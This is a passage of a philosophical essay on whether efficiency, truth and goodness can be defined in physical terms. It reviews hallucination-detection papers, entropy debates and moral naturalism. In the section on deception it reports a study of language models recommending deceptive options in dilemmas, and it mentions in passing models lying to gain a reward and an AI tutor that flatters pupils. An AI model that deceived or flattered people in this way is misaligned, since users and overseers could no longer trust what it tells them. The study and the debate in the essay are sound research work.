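The newer theories need a goal, but so does ordinary engineering. Physics notes from the University of Manchester define efficiency as the desired output divided by the costly input, and describe refrigerators and heat pumps as essentially the same machine with different purposes. According to an OpenStax physics textbook, the heat that a heat pump is meant to deliver is waste heat in a refrigerator.

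The freezer that Lindsay and Ostwald would have disagreed about delivers 3.34 joules of cooling per joule of electricity, or 4.34 joules of heat if we treat it as a kitchen heater.

Physics determines how much heat goes where. For water at 273 K and a kitchen at 293 K, the second law limits the cooling ratio to about 13.7 and the heating ratio to about 14.7. But it doesn't determine which of the two ratios is the machine's efficiency.

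The choice of which outputs to count can make a large difference. The US Environmental Protection Agency's *Methods for Calculating CHP Efficiency* lists two common measures for power plants that also supply heat, one for the whole system and one for its electricity. Suppose a plant turns 100 units of fuel into 30 units of electricity and 45 units of hot water. It is 75% efficient if people want the hot water and 30% efficient if they don't.

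People have to decide what counts as waste before they can follow Ostwald's command to waste no energy. For example, the heat a freezer gives off is a nuisance in July, but its owner may welcome it in January.

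## Truthfulness as low energy or low entropy

Truth looks like a better candidate for a physical definition than efficiency, because whether the Roman Empire fell in 476 doesn't depend on what anyone wants. Efficiency does, since a freezer's heat is waste or not depending on what its owner wants. Several recent papers propose that true statements are stable, low-energy states of a language model and that false ones are unstable. The practical aim is to detect "hallucinations", fluent statements that are false or unsupported.

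*Predictive Coding and Information Bottleneck for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Bhatt, 2026) describes a faithful answer as a "low-energy" state, in which what the model has learned agrees with the document it was given. A hallucination is a "high-energy" state, because the model has to suppress the document to assert something else. Bhatt hopes this will provide a stand-in for truth that doesn't require access to the right answers. But an answer can agree with a document and still be false. If a hospital leaflet gives the wrong dose, a chatbot is in the low-energy state when it repeats the mistake and in the high-energy state when it corrects the dose from memory.

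### DiffuTruth

In *The Energy of Falsehood*, Gautam, Talreja and Jha (2026) propose that facts are "attractors", states that a system returns to after a push, as a marble rolls back to the bottom of a bowl. Their three-step method, DiffuTruth, uses a diffusion model, a neural network that learns to remove noise from data.

1. A program converts a claim into numbers and adds random noise, stopping halfway along the scale from clean text to pure noise.
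2. The diffusion model removes the noise and produces a rebuilt claim.
3. Another model estimates the probability that the rebuilt claim contradicts the original. This probability is the "semantic energy".

If the diffusion model rebuilds the claim that the Roman Empire fell in 2020 with the date 476, the two versions contradict each other and the semantic energy is high. A true claim should keep its meaning when rebuilt and score close to zero. The score is a probability between 0 and 1, so it has no units of energy and doesn't depend on which computer runs the program.

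Gautam and colleagues tested the method on FEVER, a set of claims that people wrote by altering sentences from Wikipedia, and on HOVER, whose claims require combining several articles. They report AUROC, which is the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen false claim as more likely to be false than a randomly chosen true one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1.

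| Method | FEVER | HOVER |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic energy | 0.640 | 0.566 |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.710 | 0.525 |
| Both combined | 0.725 | 0.566 |
| Plain reconstruction error | 0.541 | 0.589 |

Semantic energy alone did worse than the classifier on FEVER, though combining them helped a little. Gautam and colleagues put more weight on HOVER, where the classifier's performance fell almost to chance and semantic energy did better. They infer that stability is a more general mark of truth than the patterns a classifier learns. But plain reconstruction error, the distance between the numbers for the original claim and those for the rebuilt one, did better still on HOVER, and they had dismissed this measure as mostly a reaction to wording. These results don't seem to support a special link between truth and semantic energy.

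### What would be stable after training on falsehoods?

Gautam and colleagues trained the diffusion model only on 20,000 FEVER claims that human annotators had marked as supported. They call the method "unsupervised" because it needs no examples of falsehoods, but it still needs people to sort the true claims from the false ones before training.

If we trained the same network on 20,000 false claims instead, including several that date the fall of Rome to 2020, it would presumably rebuild "476" as "2020", and the true claim would get the high energy. Honest mistakes in the training data can have the same effect. A network trained on geology textbooks from 1900 would probably turn "the continents move" into "the continents stay where they are".

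The standard therefore comes from the annotators, who checked the claims against Wikipedia. In their ethics section, Gautam and colleagues advise presenting the score as a "consistency metric" rather than a "truth score", and warn that censors could use it to suppress valid dissent. This is good advice, and it fits their method much better than their statement that truth is a topological property of what a model has learned.

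### HalluField and semantic entropy

In *HalluField*, Vu, Tran and colleagues (2025) define the "free energy" of a language model's answer as the sum of the negative logarithms of the probabilities that the model gives to its words. A three-word answer whose words had probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 has a free energy of about 1.02. They then ask the question again at higher "temperatures" (settings that make the model pick words more randomly, not physical temperatures) and track how the free energy and the entropy change. They expect both to change less for a hallucination, because its energy is already high.

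An older method does about as well without using an energy measure. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) ask a model the same question ten times and group the answers by meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. They calculate the Shannon entropy of the groups, which they call semantic entropy. If a model is asked which protein a cancer drug targets, and gives the right answer seven times and the same wrong answer three times, the entropy is 0.61 nats. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for an entropy that treats every wording as a different answer.

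Vu and colleagues compared the two methods on nine models and four sets of questions. Over all 36 combinations, their figures average 0.776 for HalluField, 0.779 for semantic entropy and 0.798 for the two together. HalluField's main advantage is speed, because it doesn't need a second language model to group the answers, a step that took about 41 seconds per question.

Farquhar and colleagues say that semantic entropy detects only "confabulations", wrong answers that change from one attempt to the next. If a model gives the same wrong answer every time, the entropy is zero. This happens when the model has learned a common misconception, when it lies to gain a reward, or when its reasoning fails systematically.

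Repeated errors of this kind are common in some newer tests. *From Tokens to Semantics* (Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues, 2026) compared 13 detection methods on seven sets of questions. With GPT-5.4, standard semantic entropy scored between 0.48 and 0.51 on four of the sets, which is no better than guessing, and about 0.62 on the other three. On one set about financial texts, when a question produced hallucinations, its answers all had the same meaning 99% of the time.

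Methods that use word probabilities often did better. One of them, TopK, scored between 0.56 and 0.81 with GPT-5.4. It normally adds an entropy to a measure of how much the model's confidence varies from one answer to the next. But OpenAI's interface returned only one candidate for each word, so the entropy was zero and TopK measured only the variation in confidence. No method was best everywhere, but the strongest overall were classifiers trained on labelled hallucinations, so they too relied on people who knew the right answers.

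### Are deceptive answers less stable?

*Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026), a study of deception, offers better support for the idea of attractors. It gave language models dilemmas in which being honest means losing something. In one, a manager praises you for an analysis that a teammate produced, and correcting the mistake will cost you a raise of between $1,000 and $100,000. The model must recommend either the honest option or the deceptive one. The main tests used six models with 4 billion to 30 billion parameters.

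The researchers then disturbed the models in three ways. They reworded the dilemmas, had the models reason through them again, and added a little noise to the models' internal activity as they reasoned. Each time, deceptive recommendations switched to honest ones much more often than the reverse. (When the models answered without reasoning first, the noise mostly made no difference.)

They also took pairs of reasoning traces that ended in the same recommendation, and moved step by step from the model's internal state at the end of one to its state at the end of the other. If honest states form one large region, the model should keep giving the honest answer along the whole path. Gemma 3 12B did so on all 192 paths between honest states, but kept giving the deceptive answer on only 161 of 192 paths between deceptive ones. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 294 of 294 and 146 of 294. Two smaller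 models, Qwen 3 4B and Gemma 3 4B, showed no difference until the researchers added noise.

Some of the switching would happen even without an attractor. These models favoured honesty about 80% of the time even without reasoning. If rewording a dilemma just made a model choose again, with an 80% chance of honesty, then 80% of deceptive answers would switch but only 20% of honest ones. The paths between internal states are harder to explain this way, so the attractor effect is probably real in at least some models.

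The fragility of deception may still be a product of training. Yuan and colleagues studied only models that developers had trained further to follow instructions, and they ask whether that training causes the fragility. A chatbot trained on thousands of successful scams might tell very stable lies. The study's result also concerns honesty rather than truth. The weather reporter with the jammed wind gauge is honest when it answers "no wind" in a gale, and nothing in the study suggests that its false answer would be unstable.

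### The same heat for a wrong word

Gamal Eldin calls language models "thermodynamically decoupled" because, he argues, the energy today's computers use does not depend on whether their answers are true. The Landauer bound, for instance, is the same for erasing "2020" as for erasing "476". A model may use more electricity on questions it gets wrong if it writes longer answers to them, but the difference comes from the length of the answers.

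This is a sound objection to defining truth as heat or physical energy in the machine. But Gamal Eldin also makes a statistical claim, that the entropy of a model's word choices gives no information about which of its answers are wrong. He treats the two claims as equivalent, but they aren't. A digital thermometer uses about the same power whatever temperature it displays, and the reading is still informative.

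His main evidence comes from GPT-4o-mini, which answered 1,000 mathematics problems at each of three levels.

| Problems | Correct | Mean entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 95.0% | 0.172 |
| Medium | 81.9% | 0.167 |
| Hard | 61.8% | 0.186 |

Accuracy fell by 33 percentage points while the mean entropy changed by only 0.019 nats. Gamal Eldin had decided in advance to call the entropy flat if it changed by less than 0.10 nats. That limit is generous, because the entropy could have risen by more than half and still counted as flat. But 0.019 nats is a small change, and it shows that the average entropy over a set of problems is a poor guide to how many the model got wrong.

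It doesn't show that entropy is useless for judging single answers. Suppose the results for 100 easy and 100 hard problems had looked like this.

| | Easy problems | Hard problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 95, each with 0.16 nats | 60, each with 0.10 nats |
| Wrong answers | 5, each with 0.36 nats | 40, each with 0.275 nats |
| Mean entropy | 0.17 nats | 0.17 nats |

The two averages are identical, but rejecting every answer above 0.2 nats would catch all 45 errors and lose no right answers. Right and wrong answers never separate this cleanly in real data. Measuring how well they separate requires comparing them one by one, which the averages don't allow. Farquhar and colleagues made this comparison on other tasks, and even the entropy that ignores meaning scored 0.691, well above chance.

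Averaging entropy over the words of an answer can also hide a signal. If a model gives two digits equal probability at the decisive point of a 200-word solution and has no uncertainty elsewhere, its mean entropy is only about 0.003 nats. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (2026) objects to single averages for this reason and uses the whole distribution of entropies instead.

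Gamal Eldin also offers a theorem. A model's entropy depends only on its weights, its temperature setting and the text so far, and he concludes that it can't depend on whether the task is unfamiliar. But the text so far includes the question, so entropy can still vary with how unfamiliar the task is. Similarly, how long a student hesitates depends only on the student and the question, but hesitation can still be a good sign that the student doesn't know the answer.

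### Making errors cost energy

If current machines are indifferent to their errors, engineers could try to build machines that aren't. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, define a system as thermodynamically coupled if the physical cost of an operation rises with the error of its output:

∂E_cost / ∂ε > 0, where ε = |ŷ − y*|

Here ŷ is the system's answer and y* is the correct one. The definition therefore takes the correct answer as given and doesn't explain what makes it correct. We could couple a chatbot's errors to its energy use by wiring it to a heater that switches on whenever its answer differs from an answer key. If the key contained mistakes, the chatbot would use more electricity by answering those questions correctly than by repeating the mistakes.

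Coupling energy use to error makes more sense for predictions, because we can eventually check them against what happens. A machine that forecasts tomorrow's temperature could spend energy correcting itself in proportion to its error once the temperature is measured, but there will be no such measurement for a claim about the fall of Rome.

Balani and Panda argue that without coupling, a system can't make a leap like Max Planck's introduction of the quantum in 1900. They make this claim only about the physical sciences, not about mathematics, where AI systems can already prove difficult results. They cite one such system, AlphaProof, which writes computer-checkable proofs at the level of the mathematical olympiads. A computer that checks proofs doesn't have to use more energy to reject a bad step than to accept a good one, so a machine can find difficult proofs even if its errors take no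 extra energy. Whether physics is different is an open question, and Balani and Panda have not yet tested their criterion.

### Truth is not a state of the speaker

All these measures face a simpler objection. Suppose a chatbot with no access to weather reports outputs "It is raining in Lima" on Monday and on Tuesday, with the machine in exactly the same physical state both times. It is raining in Lima on Monday but not on Tuesday. Any measure of the machine alone, whether of energy, entropy or stability, must give both outputs the same score, although only the first is true.

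This argument doesn't apply to some statements. "This chip is at 60 °C" is about the speaker itself, and the truths of arithmetic don't change from day to day. But a definition of truth also has to cover statements about places like Lima. A truth detector can work without defining truth, because training may have left a model more confident about true statements. It will fail wherever the model's confidence doesn't match what is true.

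Someone who wants a physical definition can reply that the measurement should include Lima. This seems right, because rain is as physical as anything in the chip. But then we need to know what connects the output to Lima and rain rather than to another city or snow.

The philosopher Hartry Field made this demand in 1972, in *Tarski's Theory of Truth*. The logician Alfred Tarski had shown how to define truth for a language in terms of what its names refer to and what its predicates apply to. For example, "Lima is wet" is true if what "Lima" refers to is one of the things "wet" applies to. Tarski defined reference with what amounts to a list, in which "Lima" refers to Lima, "Paris" refers to Paris, and so on.

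Field compared this to defining valence, which describes how a chemical element combines with others, by listing the number for each element. The list could be perfectly accurate, but it wouldn't explain what valence has to do with physics. Chemists explained that by tracing valence to the structure of atoms. Field wanted a similar explanation, in physical terms, of what makes a word refer to one thing and not another.

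The causes of any use of "Lima" include maps, teachers and newspapers as well as the city. So a natural first theory of reference, that a word refers to whatever causes people to use it, is incomplete without an explanation of why "Lima" refers only to the city.

Field later favoured a "deflationary" view, on which calling "snow is white" true is just a way of saying that snow is white. On this view, truth has no hidden nature for physics to discover. We would then not need a physical definition of truth, but DiffuTruth and similar methods would be attempts to find something that doesn't exist.

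### Kripke's problem with dispositions

Another idea is that meaning depends on a speaker's dispositions, or what the speaker would do in various circumstances. Dispositions are legitimate physical properties. For example, a glass is fragile because it would break if dropped, and an attractor in a neural network is a disposition to return to a certain state.

In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke argued that a person's dispositions can't determine what they mean by a word. His example is someone who has never added a number as large as 57 and now works out that 68 + 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" they have always meant "quus", which gives the same results as addition when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. Their past answers fit both rules equally well, and if they meant quus, they should have answered 5.

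Saying that they meant addition because they were disposed to answer 125 doesn't account for mistakes, which people are also disposed to make. If someone regularly forgets to carry the one, a theory on which they mean whatever they are disposed to answer implies that they are correctly following a strange rule of their own. The theory leaves out that meaning is supposed to settle what a person *should* say, which can differ from what they *will* say.

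Kripke also considered machines. A calculator that displays 5 for 68 + 57 is broken if its designer built it to add, but it works correctly if the designer wanted a quus machine. The circuits are the same in both cases, so whether the answer is a malfunction depends on something outside the calculator. The same is true of a network that keeps rebuilding "476" as "2020". Its stability shows what it is disposed to produce, but calling the result an error requires a standard that doesn't come from that stability.

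### Meaning from evolution

From the 1980s, philosophers such as Ruth Millikan developed biological theories of meaning, which they used to try to derive the standard from evolutionary history. A frog snaps its tongue at small dark things that move. On these theories, the signal in its brain means "fly", or perhaps "food", because the signal helped its ancestors survive when it coincided with food. If the frog snaps at a lead pellet that a scientist flicks past it, the signal is false. Most of a frog's signals could be false, as long as the successful ones explain why frogs have the mechanism.

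This gives an answer to Kripke that uses only physical and historical facts. Millikan's example was the male hoverfly, which chases a female by turning at an angle that depends on how fast her image moves across his eye. A fly sometimes turns the wrong way, and this really is a mistake because it departs from the rule that helped his ancestors catch mates.

One difficulty, pressed by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, is that selection may not fix a single meaning. In the ponds where frogs evolved, nearly all the small dark moving things were flies, so selection would have favoured the same mechanism whether its signal meant "fly", "food" or "small dark moving thing". On the last reading, the frog that snaps at a pellet has made no mistake. Kripke's sceptic can also ask why the hoverflies' ancestors were following the simple rule, rather than a quus-like one that differs only at speeds no hoverfly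 has ever met. Millikan answers that only the simple rule explains their success. I find that plausible for the hoverfly, but it relies on a view about which explanations are good.

That judgement is easier to accept for a hoverfly than for a word like "plus".

The theories also fit language models awkwardly. Training selects a model's mechanisms much as evolution selected the frog's, but it selects them for predicting text and pleasing the people who rate the answers. If a misconception is common in the training text, a model that repeats it is doing what training selected it to do. A biological theory might still count the statement as false, because the words get their meaning from the people who use them. But then the standard of truth comes from human language and the world, not from the model's history. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's semantic information doesn't provide a standard of truth,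 because it measures how much a signal helps a system survive, not what the signal means.

Honesty may be easier to define physically than truth, because a speaker's beliefs and statements are both states of the speaker. To check whether a chatbot believes what it says about rain in Lima, we wouldn't need to check the weather there. We would still need to know that a certain pattern of activity in the machine is a belief about that rain, which requires the account of reference Field asked for.

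## Whether heat, work and entropy depend on an agent's purposes

Someone who defines a value in terms of heat, work or entropy presumably wants quantities that don't depend on who measures them or why. Philosophers of physics disagree about whether these quantities qualify. Some think entropy depends on what an agent can do to a system. Textbooks also describe work as "useful" and heat as "waste", which raises the question of whether these quantities also depend on what the agent wants.

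### Maxwell's notebook

James Clerk Maxwell, a founder of the molecular theory of heat, held in 1878 that heat and work are both molecules in motion. We can use a moving piston to lift a weight because its molecules travel together. The molecules in a hot gas are too small, numerous and irregular for us to follow, so we call their energy heat.

Maxwell thought that energy seems to become unavailable only to beings like us, who can use some of it but not all. A being that could seize every molecule at the right moment would have no notion of dissipated energy, and neither would one that couldn't use energy at all. He compared this to a neatly written notebook, which looks orderly to the owner who understands it and to someone who can't read, but hopelessly confused to any other reader. Myrvold (2011), in *Statistical mechanics and thermodynamics*, calls heat, work and entropy "means-relative"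 on Maxwell's view.

The second law depends on the distinction between heat and work. In one version, heat can't pass from a colder body to a hotter one without some other change. But if a cold gas at high pressure pushes a piston against a hot gas at low pressure, energy passes from cold to hot. The law allows this because the energy moves as work. For a being that could track every molecule, all transfers of energy would be work, so this version of the law would never apply.

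### One gas or two?

Suppose a partition divides a box in half, with one mole of gas on each side at the same pressure and a temperature of 300 K. Someone removes the partition and the gases mix. Bob believes that both sides contain the same gas, so for him nothing has changed. He could put the partition back and be where he started, and he assigns an entropy change of zero. Alice knows that the gases differ, and she has two membranes, each of which lets one gas through and stops the other. She assigns an increase of

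ΔS = nR ln 2 = 2 × 8.314 × 0.693 ≈ 11.5 joules per kelvin

where n is the total number of moles and R is the gas constant.

Alice's figure reflects a lost chance to obtain work. Before the gases mixed, she could have used the membranes as pistons and let each gas expand slowly into the whole box, drawing heat from the room and raising a weight. This would have yielded up to about 3,460 joules, enough to lift a 70-kilogram person five metres. If Bob had watched, he would have thought she had turned heat entirely into work with no other change, which the second law forbids. Alice would have replied that the mixing of the gases was another change.

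Bob needn't have been careless. Maxwell pointed out that scientists might one day discover a difference between two gases they had thought identical, and a way to separate them. *The Gibbs Paradox* (Jaynes, 1992) imagines two kinds of argon that differ only in whether they dissolve in "Whifnium", an undiscovered element. Textbooks assign no entropy to mixing argon with argon, and this works as long as nobody has discovered Whifnium.

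Knowing about a difference is not enough, however. Myrvold (2020), in *The Science of ΘΔᶜˢ* (Maxwell's shorthand for "thermodynamics"), notes that mixing two gases of different colours would not raise the entropy unless someone could use the difference to act on one gas and not the other. His other example is paint, in which perhaps no two suspended blobs contain exactly the same number of atoms. If every such difference counted, just sliding a partition into a can of paint could lower its entropy.

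The general claim comes from Jaynes's *Gibbs vs Boltzmann Entropies* (1965), which stresses the "anthropomorphic" nature of entropy. Entropy is a function of the few variables an experimenter chooses, such as volume and energy. Someone who changes a variable the experimenter left out can produce an apparent violation of the second law. In a later paper, Jaynes concluded that two experimenters could both be right in assigning different entropies to the same system, even with every atom in the same place and moving at the same velocity.

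According to the 1965 paper, the number of microscopic states that fit the chosen variables measures both the experimenter's ignorance and how much control the experimenter has. On this reading, entropy is not a matter of opinion, because Alice's membranes work whatever anyone believes about them.

### Entropy relative to a list

In the 2020 paper, Myrvold writes the agent's means into the definition of entropy. We start with a list M of the operations that someone could perform on a system. For each way of using them to get from state a to state b, we divide the heat absorbed at each temperature by that temperature and add up the results. The entropy difference is the smallest number that none of these sums exceeds:

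S_M(a → b) = least upper bound of Σ Q/T over the operations in M

People choose which operations are on the list, but how the system responds to each one is a physical fact. The list can include operations that humans can't perform. For example, climate modellers treat volcanic emissions as something they can vary.

Myrvold also says that the label "manipulable" is neither part of fundamental physics nor fixed by it, so somebody has to add it. If he is right, a complete description of every particle in the box would not determine whether mixing the gases raised the entropy by 11.5 joules per kelvin or not at all. A definition of goodness as low entropy would be incomplete until someone specified which variables count as manipulable.

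The philosopher of physics David Wallace reached a similar view by treating thermodynamics as a control theory, a theory of how outside interventions can steer a system. His paper *Thermodynamics as Control Theory* (2014) calls thermodynamics misnamed. Newton's laws describe how planets move when nobody interferes, but a gas in equilibrium doesn't change until someone squeezes, heats or stirs it. The laws of thermodynamics describe what such interventions can achieve.

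In *Thermodynamics with and without irreversibility*, Wallace (2023) works out which parts of thermodynamics depend on the agent's degree of control. Suppose a mole of gas happens to be in one half of its box. An agent who can insert a partition fast enough to trap it there assigns it about 5.8 joules per kelvin less entropy than an agent who can't. Wallace says there is "no fact of the matter" about which figure is correct. So the rule that entropy never falls holds only relative to what a given agent can do.

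Another version of the second law holds even for an agent that can steer every molecule. No agent can extract work indefinitely from a single source of heat at one temperature. Maxwell imagined a "demon" that opens and closes a door to separate fast molecules from slow ones. Wallace accepts that it could lower the entropy of a gas for a while. But it has to record what the molecules are doing, its memory eventually fills up, and resetting the memory undoes the gain. Maxwell thought that only our clumsiness kept us from breaking this version of the law, but Wallace argues that the microscopic laws rule it out.

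### The case for objectivity

In *Is Thermodynamics Subjective?*, Robertson and Prunkl (2023) accept that entropy is relative to an agent's resources but deny that this makes it subjective. They quote the philosopher David Albert, who asked why our ignorance would make milk dissolve in coffee.

Robertson and Prunkl answer Maxwell by deriving the difference between heat and work from quantum mechanics. When the average energy of a system changes, the part of the change that comes from altered external conditions, such as the position of a piston, counts as work, and the part that comes from interaction with the surroundings counts as heat. The derivation uses quantum probabilities, which most philosophers consider the most objective kind. Robertson and Prunkl add that the maximum efficiency of engines hasn't changed, even though scientists can now manipulate single molecules and Maxwell could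 not.

They also compare entropy to time in special relativity. Observers in relative motion measure different times between the same two events, but they agree on the time in any given frame of reference. Similarly, Alice and Bob can agree that the entropy of mixing is 11.5 joules per kelvin with the membranes and zero without them. The comparison works better here than it did for Qian's goals, because Alice and Bob have no remaining disagreement once she has told him about her membranes.

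The quantum derivation is less convincing as an answer to Maxwell, because a piston is external only if we choose to leave it out of the system. Myrvold observes that scientists often treat the same variable as external in one investigation and as part of the system in another. Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, also argue that objective probabilities don't address the source of the worry, which is that thermodynamic quantities are relational. Rubino, Brukner and Manzano (2026), in *Coarse-Grained Quantum Thermodynamics*, distinguish quantities that depend on the precision of the instruments from laws that don't. All of them could accept both Alice's and Bob's figures, so much of the dispute is about what to call this dependence.

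A more substantial objection, made in *Is thermodynamics fundamental?* (2022), is that Myrvold's approach leaves out the tendency of systems to settle into equilibrium. Hot coffee cools and milk spreads through it whether or not anyone intervenes. Myrvold agrees that this happens but assigns it to a different branch of physics. Lindsay's "drift from order to disorder" is largely this tendency, so he could say that it needs no agent. That seems right, but the cooling counts as a loss only if someone could have used the heat.

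### If Norton is right about the Landauer bound

John Norton's doubts about the Landauer bound matter for proposals that use it as a universal minimum. He and the philosopher John Earman argued that the arguments for the bound, where they are sound, already assume the second law, so they can't be used to defend that law against Maxwell's demon. Myrvold adds that the bound looks like a tautology on Maxwell's view, because dissipation is defined as the transfer of energy to places where we don't keep track of it. If the bound is a tautology, engineers can't use it to work out what they can build.

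This has a limited effect on definitions of value. kT ln 2 is still a usable unit of energy even if it is not always a minimum. But the 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits per joule that Takahashi and Hayashi use for comparison would no longer be a general upper limit, and a score that counts kT ln 2 for every erased bit would apply only to machines shown to require that much energy per erasure. Robertson and Prunkl note other arguments against the demon, so the second law doesn't depend on this one.

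### Means and aims

Suppose Carol has the same membranes and the same amounts of gas as Alice. Alice wants to raise weights and regards mixing as a waste, but Carol prepares breathing gas for deep-sea divers and wants her oxygen and helium to mix. Despite their different aims, both calculate an entropy increase of 11.5 joules per kelvin from mixing. If they lost every means of treating the two gases differently, that figure would fall to zero. Entropy therefore depends on an agent's means in a way that it doesn't depend on the agent's aims.

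Aims affect which quantities people calculate. In an abstract for *Foundations of Physics @Harvard*, Myrvold describes the Maxwellian view as a theory of how agents with limited means can achieve "specified ends". Wallace points out that we could ask how much angular momentum or electric charge an agent can extract from a system, instead of how much energy. Engineers usually ask about energy because they want work. They also choose which output counts when they define an engine's efficiency.

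History may also help to explain why physicists talk about "lost" work. *Towards Pragmatist Thermodynamics* (2025) draws on Cara Daggett's account of Victorian Britain, where thermodynamics developed alongside a Protestant belief that waste and idleness were sinful. But anyone with Alice's membranes would also get 11.5, whatever they believed about waste and idleness.

Ostwald relied on the word "usable", which can refer to either means or aims. A kilogram of water at 20 °C can't drive an engine in a room at 20 °C, but in air at 0 °C it could supply up to about 2,900 joules of work. The difference lies in the surroundings, which are part of the agent's means. Whether anyone has a good use for that work is a question about aims, which temperature measurements can't answer.

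### Whose means should count?

If entropy is relative to means, a definition of value based on it has to specify whose means. Letting the gases mix wastes up to 3,460 joules by Alice's list and nothing by Bob's, so whether it violates Ostwald's imperative depends on which list is used. This doesn't rule out such a definition, because our ordinary idea of waste depends on means in much the same way. For example, nobody blames a medieval town for letting the methane from its rubbish escape, since the town had no means of using it.

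This is a bigger problem for an AI that is supposed to become more capable than its makers. Tegmark favoured physical goals because he expected them to keep their meaning as the AI learned more. But suppose engineers tell an AI to produce as little entropy as possible. As it acquires better tools, it can perform more operations, and processes that its makers considered harmless start to count as wasteful. In Wallace's limiting case, an agent can perform every operation that the microscopic laws allow, and entropy stays the same whatever the agent does. All its actions would then score the same, and the goal would be as useless as the instruction to save souls. No real machine will have that much control, but the goal's meaning could change with much less.

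The engineers could avoid this by fixing the list, for instance to the equipment available in 2026. The quantity would then be stable, and everyone could agree on its value. But a definition that was supposed to mention only physics would now include human abilities, and the engineers would need a reason to choose those abilities over Bob's or the AI's. Even with such a reason, the definition would include an agent's means but would not specify which aims are good.

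Entropies defined without reference to heat raise a similar problem. For an AI tutor that alternates between praising its pupils' intelligence and their looks, Fadli's ethical entropy is zero if we count both as a single goal, flattery, and 0.69 nats if we count them as separate goals.

If Robertson and Prunkl are right that thermodynamics is objective, the standard for judging whether an outcome is good still has to come from outside thermodynamics. Alice and Carol agree on the entropy but disagree about whether the mixing was good, so they can't settle that disagreement by appealing to the entropy. They also can't settle it by appealing to the parts of thermodynamics that hold for every agent, because they both obey those laws whatever they do.

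Even if heat, work or entropy depended on an agent's aims, that would not give us a physical definition of values. We would have to know what the agent wanted before we could calculate the quantity, so the values would come from the agent rather than from physics.

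## Whether a value can be identical with a physical property

Agents are physical, so someone who wants a physical definition could reply that agents' values are physical too. The strongest version of this reply is that a value is identical with a physical property, even if nobody could tell this from the meaning of the word. Philosophers have argued about such identities for more than a century.

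### Moore's open question

In *The Subject-Matter of Ethics*, the first chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore argued that nobody can define "good". His test is to take any proposed definition and ask whether the thing it describes is good. If the definition is correct, anyone who understands the question should know the answer, as with "He is a bachelor, but is he unmarried?" But someone can understand "This saves energy, but is it good?" and still wonder, so "good" doesn't mean "saves energy". Moore thought every other definition would fail in the same way.

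Moore compared "good" to "yellow". We can say which vibrations of light make people see yellow, but those vibrations aren't what we mean by the word. People could pick out yellow things long before anyone knew about the vibrations. Moore allowed that all good things might share some other property, just as all yellow things affect light in a certain way. He used the name "naturalistic fallacy" for the mistake of thinking that identifying this property defines "good".

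Moore also noticed that people who define "good" differently can't disagree about what is good. Suppose Ostwald uses the word to mean "saves energy", and an e/acc founder uses it to mean "produces entropy". When Ostwald calls an inefficient freezer bad and the founder calls it good, they are both right, because the freezer wastes energy and produces entropy. Their statements don't contradict each other, even though the two are supposed to disagree about which freezer to buy.

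The usual reply to Moore's argument is that "This is water, but is it H₂O?" was also an open question in 1750, even though water is H₂O. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Naturalism* (2006), most philosophers now think that Moore's argument works only against claims about what moral words mean. Some doubt that it works even against those, because if "good" has one correct definition, it also has countless incorrect ones, and finding a few that fail is no evidence that they all do.

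A physicist who says that goodness is low entropy can therefore admit that the question is open, but then needs evidence. Chemists could split water into hydrogen and oxygen and get water back by burning the two together. Nobody has found similar evidence connecting goodness with entropy.

### What supervenience does and doesn't provide

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience in Ethics* introduces the idea that two things can't differ in value without differing in some other respect. It uses an example like this. Suppose a bank manager wrongly embezzles a client's money, and a second manager takes the same amount in the same way, from an equally trusting client, with the same consequences. If everything else about the two cases is the same, it is hard to see how the second act could be right.

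"Everything else" has to include a lot. Handing someone £50 could be a gift, a bribe or the repayment of a debt, depending on what happened earlier and what the two people understood. So even if the physical facts determine the values, measuring only the AI system could leave out most of the relevant facts.

The physical facts could also determine the values without giving us a usable definition. For example, if two black-and-white pictures are identical, a given audience will presumably find both funny or neither. For pictures a thousand pixels wide and a thousand high, we could in principle define "funny to this audience" by listing the pixels of every picture that would make them laugh. But there are 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ such pictures, and we would have to know which were funny before we could write the list.

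The entry calls such a link between values and other facts "gruesome". It also points out that supervenience means only that two sets of properties vary together, and doesn't explain why they do. A few philosophers, including Kit Fine and Gideon Rosen, reject supervenience in its strongest form. They think moral principles could have been different even if all natural facts had been the same.

### Goodness as something like health

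The best-known modern case for values as natural properties comes from Richard Boyd, David Brink and Nicholas Sturgeon, the "Cornell realists", who worked or studied at Cornell University in the 1980s. They compare goodness to health. Healthy people don't all look alike, but doctors can recognise health by its causes, such as food and the absence of disease, and by its effects, such as energy and a long life. The Cornell realists think we can learn about goodness the same way, because honesty and pleasure tend to contribute to it, and it tends to lead to flourishing and peace.

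On this view, moral properties can explain events. Sturgeon argued that we believe Hitler was evil because he *was* evil, since his evil led him to do the things we judge him for. A sceptic could answer that Hitler's hatred and ambition explain his actions just as well. Sturgeon could reply that Hitler's evil consisted of that hatred and ambition.

Cornell realism doesn't support a thermodynamic definition, though. An alien could be healthy with a body nothing like ours, and Cornell realists think goodness is equally varied in its physical make-up. A kept promise and a nutritious meal can both be good without having anything simple in common. If asked which natural property goodness is, a Cornell realist can consistently answer "goodness", but that doesn't tell an engineer what to measure.

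### Jackson's argument

The Australian philosopher Frank Jackson argued for a stronger conclusion in *From Metaphysics to Ethics* (1998). His argument goes roughly as follows.

1. If two possible worlds are alike in every descriptive respect, the same acts are right in both.
2. Take any possible right act, and describe it and its world completely without using moral words. By step 1, any act that fits this description is right.
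3. Do the same for every other possible right act, and join all the descriptions with "or".
4. Every right act fits the joined description, and every act that fits it is right.
5. If two properties necessarily belong to exactly the same things, they are one property.
6. Therefore, being right is the property of fitting the joined description.

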